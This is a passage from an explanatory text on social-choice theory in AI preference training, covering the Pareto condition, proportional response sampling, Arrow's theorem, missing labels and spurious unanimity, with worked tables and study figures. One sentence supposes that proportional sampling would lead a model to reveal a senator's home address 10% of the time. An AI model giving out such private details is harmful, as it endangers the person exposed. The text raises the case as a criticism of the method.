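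Their alternative gives each statement its own correction, so the corrected reward meets both conditions as far as majority cycles allow. Only the linear part of the reward can score new responses, so the method penalises that part's mistakes and keeps the corrections small. The linear part reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences.

About a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the difference is roughly 17 reversals against 3 in each trial. Reversing a unanimous preference therefore seems to be a real but uncommon fault, at least in this dataset. The researchers measured reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting, so the results don't show which reward would do better on new responses. LCPO also assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each annotator's ranking. If no linear reward respects all the unanimous pairs, LCPO returns nothing,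 while the method of Nasipuri and colleagues still gives an answer.

### Giving each group a share of the responses

Respecting unanimous preferences does little for minorities. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty for drift would always produce the first. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the model to produce each response about as often as people rank it first.

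Pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people rank a response first, but they do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is y_i prefers it to every alternative, so their share of the population can't exceed the response's lowest win rate, u_i. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit:

$$u_i = \min_{y \ne y_i} P(y_i \succ y), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

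The method meets a form of the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers J to K, K has a win rate of zero against J, so the model never produces K.

| Response | Lowest win rate | Share who rank it first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| L | 1/3 | 0 | 25% |
| M | 2/3 | 2/3 | 50% |

L gets a quarter of the probability although it is nobody's favourite. Three annotators with the rankings L, J, K, M; M, J, K, L; and M, L, J, K would produce the same win rates, but then L would be one person's favourite and J would be nobody's. No method that uses only win rates can distinguish the two populations.

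Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both always produce the Condorcet winner and guarantee every group some fraction of its share. They therefore multiply each u_i by exp(βu_i) before calculating the probabilities. Raising β moves the model from proportional shares towards the response with the highest u_i, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

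They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The next table gives the chance that people prefer the method's choice to a random film. It also gives the proportionality score, the lowest ratio of a film's probability to the share of people who rank it first.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 77.1% | 0 |
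| Proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Groups also gained less by misreporting their preferences. Misreporting could raise the probability of a group's favourite film by 0.061 on average under standard reinforcement learning, but by less than 0.001 under the new method with β = 1.

Kim and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated evaluators, the proportional version beat the original model 61.6% of the time, while DPO beat it 85.7% of the time. The proportional version's proportionality score was only 0.09, meaning at least one group got less than a tenth of its share, but DPO scored zero. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, the gap in win rates was smaller. When groups preferred different styles, the proportional version won 84.0% of the time and DPO 84.8%, with proportionality scores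 of 0.50 and 0.38.

Proportional shares make sense for films and colours but less so for safety. If 10% of annotators preferred a response that gives a senator's home address over a refusal, the model would give the address 10% of the time.

### Why the Pareto condition is hard to combine with others

The weak Pareto condition is easy to meet on its own. Borda count meets it, and so does copying one person's ranking. Arrow's theorem concerns what happens when developers want other things too. With at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

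- It produces a complete, transitive ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- It ranks A above B if everyone does.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- It doesn't always follow one particular person.

Copying one person's ranking violates the last condition. Majority voting on each pair violates the first, because it can produce cycles. Borda count violates the third. In the example, J and L tie when all four responses are present. Removing K lowers J's score by a full point and L's by only two-thirds of a point, so L moves ahead, even though nobody has changed how they rank J against L.

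Reward models have the same weakness. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, notes that standard training can reverse the order of two responses when a third, irrelevant response is added. The proposed alternative is the Nash equilibrium, which economists call a maximal lottery. It avoids Arrow's result by returning probabilities instead of a ranking, and Maura Rivero argues that it meets probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions.

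### Missing labels and "no preference"

A unanimity test also depends on who counts as "everyone". Hollender and Kraiczy apply the Pareto condition only to pairs on which every voter has given a strict preference. If one annotator skips a pair or marks "no preference", the condition does not apply to that pair. In most preference datasets only a few annotators see each pair, so a test that required a label from every annotator would cover almost no pairs.

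Counting only the people who labelled a pair has the opposite problem, because with one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. These preferences can even form a cycle, in which case no reward can satisfy them all. The table shows how often independent labels would all agree, in either direction.

| Labels per pair | If 60% prefer A | If 95% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 52% | 91% |
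| 5 | 9% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 36% |

A disputed pair can look unanimous when it has few labels, but with many labels, a few mistaken ones can break unanimity on a pair that almost everyone agrees about. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating dominance from a sample when complete rankings are unavailable. Sampling works for majorities but can't establish unanimity. Even if all 20 sampled annotators prefer A, up to 14% of the population could prefer B, at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers could instead require, say, 95% agreement, but such a rule can produce cycles when enough responses are being compared.

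Under the weak rule, one person's "no preference" is enough to block a ranking. Under the strong rule, it doesn't block the ranking if the person means that the options are exactly equal. But if doubt or parity is also counted as equality, the cycles of Super-Strong Pareto return.

Kim and colleagues' method is also sensitive to these labels. Suppose nine annotators prefer A to B and a tenth has no preference. If the developer records the tenth label as half a win for each, B's win rate against A rises from zero to 5%, so the model may sometimes produce B.

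### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even with complete labels, unanimity may be weak evidence that a response is better. Mongin (2015) objects in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the principle doesn't distinguish people who agree for the same reasons from people who agree for different ones. He calls the second kind of agreement spurious. Such agreement is most troubling when people disagree about both what will happen and what would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out.

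Suppose a user asks an AI system about a local vote on a new bypass. Response A explains the arguments in detail, while response B only explains how to vote. One annotator wants the bypass and the other opposes it.

| Annotator | Wants | Expected chance of a yes vote after A | After B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 80% | 50% | A |
| Second | no | 20% | 50% | A |

Each annotator expects A to produce the vote they want 80% of the time, so both prefer it to B. Their predictions can't both be right, and if they agreed on how A would affect the user, at most one of them would prefer it. If the truth were halfway between their estimates, A would be no better than B for either of them. This problem differs from errors that reward models share, because the annotators both prefer A on the basis of opposite predictions.

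Mongin objects to treating the two annotators' agreement as binding. A developer can accept this objection without ranking B higher, by leaving the pair undecided. Someone could defend the Pareto principle by pointing out that choosing B would go against what both annotators want, but that doesn't answer Mongin's objection.

Another reply is to keep the principle but judge everyone's interests by the same beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) takes this approach to voting rules. Its example has two camps that both support a two-thirds rule because each expects to have two-thirds of the votes. In the bypass case, we would check whether both annotators would prefer A if it produced a yes vote 80% of the time, and whether both would prefer it if that figure were 20%. In each case, one of them would prefer B, so A would no longer have unanimous support.

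*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when everyone starts from the same imprecise beliefs, represented as a set of possible probabilities. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a different difficulty, in which experts all value an option at 100 but hold different beliefs about the events that determine its value. A decision-maker could reasonably doubt their shared valuation and choose a safer option, though unanimity is more convincing when there is good reason to trust the experts.

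In preference training, the wording of the question can prevent some spurious agreement. If the developer asks annotators which response explains the bypass more accurately, their hopes for the vote shouldn't affect their answers, and agreement on A would be evidence that A is more accurate. When a judgement depends on what a response will lead people to do, the developer can ask annotators for their predictions separately, or show the responses to undecided voters and measure the effect.
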